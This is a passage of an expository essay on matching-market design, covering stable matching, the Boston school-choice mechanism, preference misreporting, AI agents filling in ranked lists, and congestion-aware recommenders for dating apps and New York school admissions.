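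Kagel and Roth argue that a clearinghouse can also stop unravelling if it forces everyone to comply at every stage, or if matching early has large enough drawbacks. So stability matters most where people can make private deals and have a lot to lose from a bad match. Patients who need a liver can't privately arrange to get one from the national pool, so the liver service has little reason to aim for stability as a way to prevent unravelling.

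### When the rankings are wrong

A clearinghouse can only check stability against the lists it receives. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two workers and two firms in which one mistaken ranking leads to an unstable matching. Both workers prefer the first firm, and each firm truly prefers a different worker. If the first firm gets its ranking backwards, the computed matching gives each firm the worker it likes less. This matching is stable according to the submitted lists, but under the true preferences the first firm and the worker it passed over are a blocking pair.

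In markets that repeat, people can correct such mistakes. Mirfakhar and colleagues prove that if each worker interviews with just two firms per round, the market can learn a truly stable matching, and the total loss stays bounded however many rounds follow. This result is encouraging for freelance platforms but less useful for a doctor who goes through the residency match once.

More applications don't necessarily help. In Weinberg and Zou's model, universities can't fully judge from an application whether a student would fit in, but students tend to know, so universities can learn about fit from who applies. If applying becomes too easy, students apply everywhere and universities lose that information. Both sides can end up with worse matches, even though the universities have more applicants to choose from.

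AI scores raise a further problem because many employers may use the same ones. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares a market where every employer uses one algorithm with a market where each makes its own estimate. In both, an estimate is the applicant's true value plus a random error, and the market reaches the matching that is stable given those estimates. With a shared algorithm, an applicant gets a job if her one estimate is above a common cutoff. With separate estimates, she needs only one employer to rate her above the cutoff, so her highest estimate determines whether she gets a job.

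In this model, judging applicants by the highest of several independent scores selects better people than judging them by one shared score. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1 and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With a single shared estimate, an applicant worth 0.4 will outscore one worth 0.6 about 32 percent of the time. With 25 independent estimates each, nearly everyone's most favorable error is close to 0.5, so luck adds about the same amount to everybody. The weaker applicant's highest estimate then beats the stronger one's less than 1 percent of the time. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of employers grows, separate evaluation selects almost exactly the best applicants, while the shared algorithm's mistakes do not diminish. This holds even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any one employer.

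Applicants have some reason to like the shared algorithm. The number of jobs stays the same, so just as many people find work, and everyone who does gets their first choice, because an applicant who clears the cutoff at one employer clears it everywhere. Submitting extra applications doesn't improve anyone's chances, which helps people who can't send many. Strong applicants whom the algorithm underrates lose out, since no other employer will correct the mistake.

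This theoretical model assumes that employers all want the same people, that their errors are independent, and that extreme errors are rare. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that if the errors have a long enough tail, employers who evaluate people separately in a large market end up choosing uniformly at random, because with enough employers, anyone can be hired on the basis of one extreme overestimate.

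When a system computes a matching from AI scores, the matching is stable only with respect to those scores. An auditor who uses the same scores to look for blocking pairs will find none, however bad the scores are. The matching may also survive for years, because a hospital that has underrated an applicant doesn't know that it should want her. If the system doesn't unravel, participants see no better deal, but that is weaker evidence that no better deal exists if they all get their information from the same model.

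### Stability without a clearinghouse

Most dating apps let people search and choose for themselves. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, asked whether this leads to roughly the same pairs as deferred acceptance would. They studied 3,004 men and 2,783 women on a dating site in Boston and San Diego, and estimated their preferences from which profiles they viewed and which of those users they then sent a first email. They ran deferred acceptance on the estimated preferences 100 times and compared the simulated couples with real ones, counting two users as a real match if they had exchanged contact details or written something like "let's meet".

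The real and simulated couples were similar in most respects. The correlation between partners' ages was 0.70 in both. For education it was 0.12 in the real couples and 0.15 in the simulated ones, and for income it was 0.15 and 0.10. The correlations for looks differed more, at 0.31 and 0.16, possibly because many users posted no photo. The results were almost the same whether the simulated men or women proposed.

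The averages could be similar even if many individuals were badly matched, so Hitsch and colleagues also checked how highly people would rank their real and simulated partners. The simulated partner ranked 64 places higher than the real one for men and 57 for women, on lists of well over a thousand. But this comparison is biased against the real couples, who could respond to qualities in each other that the model didn't include. To measure this bias, the researchers treated one set of simulated stable couples as real data and ran the same test. The gap was even larger, about 115 places, so the bias could explain all of the apparent improvement. They conclude that the site was approximately efficient. However, the test would have missed a modest loss, and it didn't measure whether the couples were happy.

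Newer evidence suggests that the site strongly affects who matches with whom. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a dating platform where users normally incur a cost to find out whether someone likes them. When some users got this information free, they matched with people less similar to themselves. An earlier version of the study, *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, simulated deferred acceptance and found that the platform's obstacles to searching had made matching significantly less efficient. Similarity between partners therefore depends partly on how hard it is to keep searching, so designers shouldn't treat it purely as evidence of what people want.

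### How many options stability requires

Deferred acceptance assumes that people know everyone they might want, but a dating app's users see only a small fraction of the other members. In the example with scores, suppose B and Y never come across each other. If A and X pair up, B and Y are both left alone, while the unstable alternative would give all four a partner. When people have few options, stability can reduce the number of matches as well as their total quality.

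Aguiar and Hong (2026), in *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching*, calculate how large this effect is in a big market with equal numbers on both sides. Each person has an average of d options, meaning potential partners where both would accept the match, and these arise at random. When d is large, the share of people left unmatched is roughly

e^(−√d) under any stable matching, and e^(−d) under the matching that pairs up the most people

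To match 99 percent of people, a stable system needs about 21 options per person, while the matching with the most pairs needs about 5. For 90 percent, the figures are about 6 and 2. A better stable algorithm can't match more people, because every stable matching leaves out the same people.

Real options aren't random, because popular people have many more than others. Aguiar and Hong therefore also tested the idea on data from 21 speed-dating events where participants had rated each other. They counted a pair as an option only if both people had asked for another date, and hid most of these options to imitate an app's limited display. When the options shown were chosen at random, stable matching found partners for 51.0 percent of the smaller side at each event, while the matching with the most pairs, stable or not, found partners for 56.2 percent. When the same number of options was shown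 in the order deferred acceptance would reach them, stable matching found partners for 60.8 percent. Choosing better options to show therefore increased matches more than giving up stability did. But the simulation used everyone's actual ratings, which an app would have to predict, and assumed that people would give the same ratings whatever order they met in.

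## Misreporting preferences

Deferred acceptance produces a matching that is stable for the lists people submit, but it may not be stable for their true preferences if those lists are false. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Participants therefore don't need to guess what others will report before submitting their own lists.

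### Why no stable system is safe for everyone

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no mechanism can guarantee a stable matching and also be strategy-proof for both sides. The earlier example of Priya and Tom shows why. Priya's first choice is City, which prefers Tom, and Tom's first choice is Lakeside, which prefers Priya. One stable matching therefore gives both doctors their first choice, and the other gives both hospitals theirs.

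If the mechanism picks the stable matching that doctors prefer, City can get its first choice, Tom, by claiming he is the only doctor it would hire. The only stable matching for that list sends Tom to City. If the mechanism picks the one that hospitals prefer, Priya can do the same by listing only City. The problem is worse when schools or hospitals fill several places each. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) note in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that no stable mechanism is then strategy-proof for the schools, so letting them make the offers wouldn't help.

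Under deferred acceptance, the side that proposes can't gain by misreporting its preferences. When applicants propose to hospitals, a rejection from one hospital doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at the others, because each hospital judges her by its own ranking and ignores where she ranked it.

The proof uses the fact that the same people go unmatched in every stable matching. Suppose some false list would get a doctor a job at Mercy. The resulting matching would still be stable if she had listed only Mercy, so with that one-name list she has a job in every stable matching. Now suppose she submits her true list, cut off after Mercy. If that left her without a job, the resulting matching would also be stable for the one-name list, which is impossible because she has a job in all of those matchings. So the shortened list gets her Mercy or better, and her full true list gives the same result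 because the algorithm never reaches the hospitals she ranks below Mercy.

### Immediate acceptance in Boston

Many cities have assigned school places by a different rule, immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism. In the first round, each school considers only the pupils who ranked it first, admits them in order of priority and makes those places final. In the second round, it offers any remaining places to pupils who ranked it second, and so on.

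Suppose three schools have one place each. Ann and Bea both rank S1 first, S2 second and S3 third, while Cal ranks S2 first, S1 second and S3 third. Ann has top priority at S1, and Bea has top priority at S2. If everyone reports their true rankings, S1 takes Ann in the first round and S2 takes Cal, its only applicant. S2 is then full when Bea's second choice is considered, so she gets S3 despite having top priority at S2. If she lists S2 first instead, S2 takes her ahead of Cal, who ends up at S3.

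Under deferred acceptance, Bea can list her true preferences. S1 turns her down, she applies to S2, and S2 drops Cal because it had accepted him only provisionally. The final assignment is the same as when she lied under the Boston rule, but only one of the three pupils got the school they listed first, whereas under the Boston rule the city could announce that two did.

Boston's real statistics had the same flaw. In 2001-02, between 77 and 86 percent of pupils entering the main grades got the school they had listed first. After a 2003 newspaper article about the system's weaknesses, officials met the four economists who wrote the Boston paper and asked them to show that families were gaming the system. The city's guide already advised parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of their "first choice". A parents' group recommended either putting an undersubscribed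 school first or following a popular first choice with a safe second one.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found signs in the lists that families followed this advice. For example, 151 families ranked the Lyndon, a popular elementary school, first, and only 45 ranked it second. Ranking it second was useless because the school filled up in the first round.

Other families also made the mistake of ranking two oversubscribed schools first and second. Of the elementary applicants who did this, 391 had no special priority at their first choice, and 29 percent of those 391 got none of the schools they listed. The researchers also looked at 159 elementary applicants who ranked at least two schools and got none of them. If just one of them had removed the oversubscribed schools from the top of their list, that applicant would have had a 64 percent chance of getting a listed school. The city placed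 pupils who got no listed school wherever it had room, usually at schools with lower test scores than the ones they had wanted.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models a city where some families report their preferences honestly and others submit the best possible list given what everyone else does. In equilibrium under the Boston rule, the honest families in effect lose priority to the sophisticated ones. Sophisticated families do at least as well in their best equilibrium under this rule as they would under deferred acceptance. This fairness argument helped persuade Boston, whose school committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance in July 2005.

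Boston also considered top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which pupils can trade priorities. If two children each have priority at the school the other wants, they swap. Like the swap in Roth's example, this can help both children but create a blocking pair involving a third. The superintendent recommended deferred acceptance partly because it was easier to explain. He also noted the argument that a child who has priority at a school because a sibling goes there shouldn't be able to trade that priority.

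### The case for the old rule

Ranked lists don't show how strongly people want things. Under the Boston rule, listing a popular school first is risky, so a family's willingness to do it is some evidence of how much they want the school. Suppose three schools have one place each, a lottery breaks ties, and three pupils value the schools as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 10 | 2 | 0 |
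| Eli | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fay | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Dana, Eli and Fay have the same true ranking, so under deferred acceptance each has a one-in-three chance of each school. On average, Dana and Eli get 4 points and Fay gets 6. Under the Boston rule, Fay can list Y first and be certain to get it, for 8 points. Dana and Eli then each have an even chance of X, for an average of 5. All three expect more points than under deferred acceptance, and nobody can gain by changing their list.

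But this depends on families working out which lists to submit. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites a laboratory study in which people under the Boston rule misreported their preferences but didn't find the misreports that would have served them best, even after practice in simple markets. Willingness to gamble on a school is also a poor measure of how much a family wants it when some families can afford a private school and so have less to lose.

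Still, honest families don't always lose under the Boston rule. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study large markets where many pupils have the same priority. They prove that many honest pupils may prefer the Boston rule while many sophisticated pupils prefer deferred acceptance, and that the reverse can also happen. If cautious families avoid a popular school, an honest pupil who lists it first has fewer rivals in the lottery.

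The argument about fairness is therefore less general than it seemed in 2005. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also could not measure how much welfare was lost under the old rule, because nobody knew families' true preferences. There is stronger evidence that families were spending effort on strategy and that some were making harmful mistakes. Variants of the rule have remained in use elsewhere, and *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists Barcelona's schools and Chinese college admissions as examples.

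### People who misreport when honesty is safe

Strategy-proofness removes the reason to lie, but some people still do. They are hard to detect because researchers rarely know anyone's true preferences. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found an exception in the Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology, which adopted a form of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, so almost everyone should have ranked the funded place higher.

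In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5 percent) ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had told applicants repeatedly that ranking honestly was the best strategy and that programmes would never see their lists. A few applicants might have had a reason to dislike funding, but in 24 of the 289 lists that covered several such programmes, the applicant favoured funding at one programme and not at another, which is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

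Most of these mistakes did no harm. Hassidim and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 10 of 130 misreporting applicants lost a scholarship, worth at least about $2,000 a year, because of how they had ranked it. Applicants whom no programme wanted were more than twice as likely to misreport, and they had little chance of a scholarship anyway. But the test detects only one kind of misreport, so it can't measure how many people moved a favourite programme down their list because they expected a rejection.

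Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their real lists to the NRMP. Each student ranked five imaginary programmes and received a gift card worth between $7.50 and $50, depending on which programme took them, or $5 if none did. The best strategy was to rank the programmes by the value of the card, but 23.3 percent did not. These students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of this gap arose because students who were randomly assigned low test scores earned less and were also more likely to misreport.

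Students who said they had misreported their preferences in the real match were also more likely to do so in the experiment, at 33.0 percent against 22.6 percent, even though its imaginary programmes may not have mattered much to them. In an earlier survey by Rees-Jones, which Hassidim and colleagues describe, 17 percent of 579 students said their NRMP list wasn't their true order of preference, though only 5 percent gave strategy as the reason.

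People seem to misreport most when they expect to lose. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory game by the economist Shengwu Li. Groups of four ranked cash prizes, and a random score decided who chose first. Players with the lowest score were about three times as likely to misreport as those with the highest. Because the scores were random, this difference can't be due to ability.

People may misreport because they are confused about the rules, or because they want to avoid disappointment. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) argues that a pupil may deliberately leave out a school she would love, because hoping for it and then losing it would hurt. Her list would be false by the standard definition but may be right for her. Rees-Jones and Skowronek reminded half their students where they expected to match, and it made no difference to how many misreported.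 This is only slight evidence against the disappointment theory, because the reminder was mild and the stakes were small.

### Making honesty obvious

Li looked for mechanisms where people can see that honesty is safe without working out what others might do. He calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a person has to choose, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of lying.

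Taking turns is a simple example. When your turn comes, you pick from what is left, and picking anything but your favourite leaves you with something worse. You could instead submit a ranked list to a computer that makes the same picks for you. The result is the same, but you have to trust or work out that listing your honest order can't hurt you. In Li's experiment, 29 percent of such lists were out of order, even though the prizes were sums of money. According to *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, most of the mistakes disappeared when players took turns.

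Deferred acceptance doesn't meet this standard. A doctor who honestly puts City first might end up at Mercy, but if she falsely puts Lakeside first, she might get Lakeside. To see that the lie can't help, she has to think through what City and the other doctors would do in each case. *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) proves that redesigning the procedure can't solve this in general. One exception is a market where every school ranks pupils in the same order, since pupils can then take turns choosing. Elsewhere, a designer who insists on stability has to rely on people either understanding why honesty is best or trusting the advice to be honest.

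Good advice may help people rank honestly. In the medical experiment, students who had received advice from the NRMP's website were about 10 percentage points more likely to do so, after adjusting for their scores and other differences. Advice from fellow students made no clear difference after the same adjustment. But students chose whether to seek advice, so those who read the website may have been more careful to begin with.

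### AI systems that fill in the list

An AI adviser could explain the rules to an applicant or submit a list for her. Hoshino and colleagues tested how language models behave in this role. They used versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that are now well behind the best models. Each market had five applicants and five places. They gave each applicant's agent its applicant's preferences, everyone else's preferences and a description of the rules, then asked it to submit a ranking.

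Under deferred acceptance, the agents reported their preferences truthfully about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for people in an earlier experiment with the same two markets. The agents sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy although the instructions mentioned neither, so they had presumably learned both from published text. They were less reliable under top trading cycles, where Gemini typically reported truthfully only 70 to 90 percent of the time, even though truthful reporting is just as safe there.

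Under the Boston rule, the agents misreported heavily, and those that did often got better matches than if everyone had been honest. If only some families had such an adviser, the advantage that Pathak and Sönmez describe would grow. It might shrink if every family had an equally good one, but officials would learn even less from the lists about which schools people liked. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets with AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets with only humans.

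The agents in the experiment started with complete and correct preferences. A real adviser would have to ask its user for hers, which is the hardest part of the job. If she mentions only the schools she thinks she can get into, the adviser may faithfully submit a list that leaves out schools she would prefer.

### What a model learns from rankings and applications

The same problem affects systems that learn people's tastes from their behaviour. Suppose a job seeker applies only when the expected benefit is greater than the effort:

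her estimate of the chance of getting the job × its value to her > cost of applying

For example, a job seeker might value one job at 100 but think she has a 5 percent chance of getting it, so applying is worth 5 to her. She values another job at 20 and thinks she has a 50 percent chance, so applying is worth 10. If she values the time and effort of each application at 6, she applies only for the second job. A model trained on her applications will rank the second job above the first. If she has underestimated her chances, a recommender that uses this ranking will keep showing her jobs that she wants less, and will never collect the data that could correct it.

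Liking someone on a dating app takes almost no effort, so likes may be less strategic than job applications. But a user who expects to be ignored may still skip someone he would have been glad to meet.

When the economists in Boston asked whether every family near the Lyndon ranked it first, officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority. A model trained on those lists would have learned that many families who lived near the school didn't want it. The officials wrote in a 2005 memo that from the lists "we cannot make assumptions about where families truly wish to enroll". They wanted to know what would happen if they redrew the areas that gave children priority, but they couldn't tell from the old lists, because families would have changed their strategies in response to the new map. For the same reason, a model that predicts applications well under one set of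 rules can fail under another.

Economists have tried to separate families' true preferences from their strategic choices by assuming that some families respond perfectly to the rules and the rest are honest. The Israeli evidence includes people who fit neither group, because they misreport even when they have nothing to gain. It also makes it harder to interpret studies that treat lists from strategy-proof systems as true preferences, including the finding that New York parents don't favour more effective schools among those with similar pupils. If parents left out effective schools because they expected a rejection, their lists would understate how much they valued good teaching. Limits on list length add to the problem, because a family that likes more schools than it can list has to guess which ones are worth including.

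A field experiment in Mexico City shows how beliefs can affect the preferences people report. Pupils there rank high schools before taking the exam that determines their priority. According to Hassidim and colleagues, Matteo Bobba and Veronica Frisancho gave pupils a mock exam and told some of them their scores. Pupils who had underestimated themselves and then learned their scores listed an 18 percent higher share of academic programmes than similar pupils who didn't learn theirs. Bobba and Frisancho thought the pupils had learned which schools suited their ability, while Hassidim and colleagues think they may have learned that they had a chance of getting in. Nobody can tell from the lists alone which explanation is right, and this is also a problem for anyone who trains a model on them.

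Some research on learning algorithms, including work by Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis, assumes that participants report truthfully to the platform while it learns whom to match. A designer who can't assume this could ask people how much they want an option and, separately, how likely they think they are to get it. Telling everyone their estimated odds, as New York does, would also make their guesses more alike and easier to model.

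Advice also changes the lists that applicants submit. In Chiang and colleagues' randomised trial in New York, 16.4 percent of applicants who received personal recommendations ranked at least one of the recommended programmes, while 10.5 percent of the comparison group ranked a programme that the system would have recommended to them. Some applicants may have discovered a school they truly preferred, and others may have wanted a safe option. A model trained on the next year's lists would treat both choices as preferences, so some of what it learned would reflect the city's own advice.

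## Congestion when many people are steered to the same few

Congestion is the loss that occurs when a person or school receives more attention or applications than they can act on. A woman with sixty new likes can't answer them all, and a school with thirty free places has to turn away the thirty-first pupil, even if her chances looked good when she applied. New York's trial gave personal recommendations to 444 applicants, far too few to change anyone's odds in a city with about 72,000 applicants a year. If the city had sent the same advice to everyone who qualified for it, the odds used in the advice might no longer have been accurate.

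Ranking by predicted success causes congestion even if every prediction is right. Suppose an app shows each of 100 men one woman, and each man has a 10 percent chance of a mutual like if he sees Grace and an 8 percent chance if he sees anyone else. Grace ranks first for every man, so the app shows her to all of them, which produces 10 mutual likes on average, all with her. Showing each man a different woman would produce about 8 on average, each with a different woman. Showing everyone Grace produces more mutual likes, but she can't get to know ten men at once.

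CoupLink's dating rate works the same way. A woman who is widely liked, logs in often and returns most likes will have a high rate with nearly every man. In simulations by Sekiya and colleagues, ranking by this rate left many women with no recommendations, while a small group received far more likes and dates than the rest.

Job recommenders can also cause congestion. Bied and colleagues acknowledge that theirs ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker, so it may send many people to the same vacancy and lower their chances of being hired. Avoiding this would mean choosing everyone's recommendations together. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) does roughly that by giving an ordinary job recommender a second goal of spreading vacancies more evenly over job seekers. On two sets of real job data, the method did well on measures of both evenness and accuracy. But *ReCon* defines congestion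 as inequality in how often the system recommends each item, and unequal exposure does no harm by itself, since a warehouse with fifty openings should appear on more lists than a bakery with one.

### Effective dates

To measure the cost of congestion on a dating app, Sekiya and colleagues count what they call effective dates. A "date" in their sense is a mutual like. They assume that a woman who gets several dates in one day picks one of them at random to pursue, so if she has three, each is worth a third of an effective date. The software can't know in advance how many she will get, but it can add up the dating rates of all the men it shows her to. This gives her expected number of dates, m. If each man's chance is small and independent of the others', the actual number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. Averaging over that distribution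 gives

value of each date = (1 − e^(−m)) / m

At m = 0.5 each date counts for 0.79, and at m = 3 it counts for 0.32. Suppose Mia expects 3 dates and Nora expects 0.5. Mia's dates are worth 0.95 and Nora's 0.39, for a total of 1.34. If the app moves one expected date from Mia to Nora, Mia's 2 dates are worth 0.86 and Nora's 1.5 are worth 0.78. The total rises to 1.64, although the expected number of dates is still 3.5.

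Multiplying the value of each date by m gives 1 − e^(−m), the chance that a woman gets at least one date that day. Maximising effective dates therefore means maximising the number of women who get at least one date. This can reduce the total number of dates. For example, taking one expected date from Mia would increase effective dates even if Nora gained only 0.16 of a date in return.

Sekiya and colleagues use the random pick to keep the formula simple, and don't offer it as a theory of how women behave. A woman with three dates can choose the man she likes best, so the extra dates have some value to her. If her enjoyment of each man's company is a random amount between 0 and 1, her favourite is worth on average 0.5 with one date, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three. Moving a date from a woman with three to a woman with none still raises their total, from 0.75 to 1.17. But once everyone has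 several dates, spreading them more evenly adds little. The formula also treats each day separately, though a woman who is still talking to Monday's match may ignore Tuesday's.

### Capping expected dates

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of men to whom the app shows each woman. Sekiya and colleagues argue that this limits the wrong thing, because a woman never learns how many men saw her profile. She notices likes and dates. A hundred men with a 0.1 percent chance each will bring her 0.1 dates on average, and a hundred men with a 2 percent chance will bring her two. They therefore cap the expected number of dates, in a procedure they call exposure-constrained deferred acceptance:

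1. The software calculates the dating rate for every pair and sorts the pairs from highest to lowest.
2. It takes the pair at the top. If the man has room on his list for the day and the woman is below her cap, it puts her on his list and adds the pair's dating rate to her running total.
3. If the full rate would take her over the cap, the software shows her to him only some of the time. With a cap of 1.5, a running total of 1.48 and a next pair at 0.04, he has an even chance of seeing her.
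4. Once a woman reaches her cap, the software skips her remaining pairs, and those men get women further down instead.

In ordinary deferred acceptance, a hospital may drop a doctor it has provisionally accepted when a better one applies. That can't happen here, because the man and woman in each pair rank each other by the same number and the software considers the highest numbers first. One pass through the sorted list therefore gives the same result as the full procedure, which makes the method fast enough for a large app.

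Sekiya and colleagues simulated the cap with data on about 8,000 men and 5,000 women from Kanto, the region around Tokyo. Each man received 65 suggestions a day. They predicted the following daily results.

| Women ranked by | Likes per woman | Dates per man | Effective dates per man | Men with a date | Women with a date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that he likes her | 5.38 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
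| Chance of a mutual like | 3.69 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| Chance of a mutual like, capped at 1.5 expected dates | 3.66 | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Most of the improvement again came from ranking by mutual interest, which tripled the number of dates. Adding the cap cut dates by a quarter but raised effective dates by about 8 percent. The cap also helped women but lowered men's chance of getting any date by about a fifth.

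The cap has to be fairly loose to help. In the smaller simulated market of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, limiting each woman to 25 men cut dates by 14 percent without increasing effective dates, while a limit of 40 increased effective dates by 5 percent. A tight cap rules out promising pairs, but congestion returns if the cap is very loose. In the larger market, the best cap tested was 1.5 expected dates, about ten times the average woman's number, so it constrained only the few women with the most expected dates. The best limits on the number of men or likes achieved a little over half that gain.

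### The CoupLink rollout

For two weeks from 13 January 2026, CoupLink used the capped system in Kanto and kept its existing system in Kansai and Tokai, the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. Sekiya and colleagues compared the change in results in Kanto with the change in the other two regions.

The lists changed as intended, with fewer predicted dates and slightly more predicted effective dates. Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes a day than they otherwise would have. There was no detectable change in dates, effective dates, or the share of users who got a date. All four measures of messaging fell slightly, and two of the declines were borderline significant. The full results show a clear effect on only one kind of user behavior, likes, although the paper's abstract describes the experiment as confirming the simulated effects.

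Sekiya and colleagues then excluded the top 0.1 percent of "receiver-days" (one woman's results on one day). Without these, effective dates rose by a statistically significant amount, the chance of a date rose for both sexes at a weaker level of significance, and messaging didn't change. They got similar results when they excluded the top 0.5 or 1 percent.

Before the rollout, the top 0.1 percent of women in Kanto received 4.6 percent of all recommendations. These women returned an unusually high share of likes, but after a mutual like they exchanged messages only about a third as often as other women did. The old ranking favoured them because it counted a returned like as success, whether or not a conversation followed. If the cap mostly removed mutual likes that rarely led to a conversation, the loss may not have mattered much.

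But the cap works by taking attention from the most popular women, so excluding them leaves out much of the loss but keeps the gains. If the cap had moved attention to women who were more likely to write, total messaging should have risen, and it didn't. Sekiya and colleagues registered the trial the day before it began, and the public part of the registration doesn't mention excluding anyone. To their credit, they report the full results first and present the exclusion as a secondary analysis.

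The comparison is also limited because it covers only two regions. The researchers switched a whole region at once because men and women in one city share a pool. If half the men in Tokyo had used the capped system, they would have liked women whom the other half were also seeing, and the two halves would have affected each other's results. Using distant regions avoids this. Although a random number decided which region got the cap, anything else that changed in Tokyo but not in Osaka during those two weeks would look like an effect of the software. Sekiya and colleagues therefore treat their significance tests as suggestive.

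### Prices instead of caps

A recommender can also discourage crowding with imaginary prices that exist only in its calculations. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2019), in *Prediction and Congestion in Two-Sided Markets*, designed one for SweetRing, a Taiwanese dating service with about three men for every woman. The software estimates how much each man would like each woman and subtracts a "matching cost", which is higher when more men want her or when she is likely to prefer other men to him. It adjusts these costs until demand balances on both sides, then shows each man the women with the highest remaining scores.

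In tests on past data, standard algorithms kept recommending the same people. The number of different people they recommended was less than 30 percent of their number of recommendations. With matching costs, it was over 60 percent. In a simulation where people proposed to each other as in deferred acceptance, matching costs also halved the number of rounds the market needed to settle.

*Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2023) reports a field experiment on a dating platform in which a recommender based on this kind of model produced substantially more matched couples than the competing algorithms and spread recommendations more evenly. National Taiwan University's summary of the experiment, *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (2023), puts the gain at "more than 1.2 times more" matches, which could mean 20 percent more or 120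 percent more.

This result is more favorable to congestion control than the CoupLink result, but the experiment split one platform's users into groups. If the groups drew on the same pool of partners, some of the extra couples may have included people who would otherwise have paired with someone in the comparison groups. The experiment also changed both how well the recommendations fitted each user and how evenly they were spread, so the gain may not all have come from reducing congestion.

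### Admission odds in New York

False match scores on OkCupid were partly self-fulfilling. New York's admission odds could have the opposite effect, because telling many pupils that a programme is a safe choice can make it unsafe. Chiang and colleagues simulated this risk before sending any recommendations. They took pupils' lists from the 2024-25 cycle, assumed that a certain share of those who got advice would rank one recommended programme first, and reran the match.

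The advice was for pupils at middle schools that sent few of their pupils to high-performing high schools. About 11,500 of these pupils had a High chance of admission, meaning at least 99 percent, at one or more of 56 high-performing programmes within 45 minutes of home. The simplest approach is to tell every such pupil about every such programme. If 20 percent of pupils took the advice, 7 of the 56 programmes would accept fewer than 80 percent of the applicants whose chance had been High. If half of pupils took it, 15 programmes would. Earlier interventions in the city gave everyone at a middle school the same list. That approach did much worse, with most programmes rejecting more than half of their applicants even when only 20 percent of pupils took the advice.

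Pupils with the fewest options suffered most, because they tend to live near one another and so get the same suggestion. At 20 percent take-up, among pupils who applied to a programme on this advice, only 51.6 percent of those with a single eligible programme got in, compared with 91.3 percent of those with five or more.

Chiang and colleagues therefore limit how many pupils hear about each programme. To set the limits, they first simulate the match with every eligible pupil hearing about every eligible programme, and check what share of High-rated applicants each programme accepts. Where the share is too low, they reduce the number of recommendations for that programme and simulate again, until every programme meets the target. With 56 programmes, this takes about a day of computing.

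They then decide which pupils get the recommendations. Each pupil's benefit counts as the square root of the number of recommendations she receives, so two recommendations for one pupil count as 1.41, while one each for two pupils count as 2. The software therefore gives as many pupils as possible a first recommendation before it gives anyone a second. Chiang and colleagues prove that any formula in which each further recommendation adds less than the one before gives the same best allocations.

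In the simulation, at 20 percent take-up, the capped method placed more pupils in programmes it had recommended to them than unlimited advice did (1,744 against 1,597), and it used fewer recommendations (16,175 against 26,325). The acceptance rate for pupils with one eligible programme rose from 51.6 to 76.2 percent.

The team was more cautious in the autumn 2025 trial, using only 15 programmes and setting the limits to hold the 95 percent floor even if 40 percent of pupils followed the advice. They emailed the families of 444 pupils and compared these pupils with 822 others, for whom they worked out what the software would have recommended. Pupils in the emailed group were more likely to list a recommended programme (16.4 percent against 10.5) and to end up in one (5.6 percent against 3.3). The difference in applications is fairly solid (p = 0.011), but the difference in matches could more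 easily be due to chance (p = 0.071, or 0.104 without adjusting for borough and school size).

No pupil was rejected by a programme that the emails had recommended, but this is weak evidence that the limits work. Only 25 pupils in the emailed group got far enough down their lists for a recommended programme to consider them. Among the pupils who received no email, 27 of 28 got in. With so few applicants spread over 15 programmes, unlimited advice would probably not have caused congestion either. The trial shows that families use such advice, but the evidence that the limits prevent congestion still comes from simulation.

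Limits based on last year's applicants may also be wrong this year. When the team recalculated them with data from the year of the trial, the limits for 4 of the 15 programmes fell to zero. Those programmes could no longer meet the 95 percent floor even without extra recommendations. Most of the other limits changed less, some up and some down. A city that relied on such limits for every pupil would need a wide margin for error.

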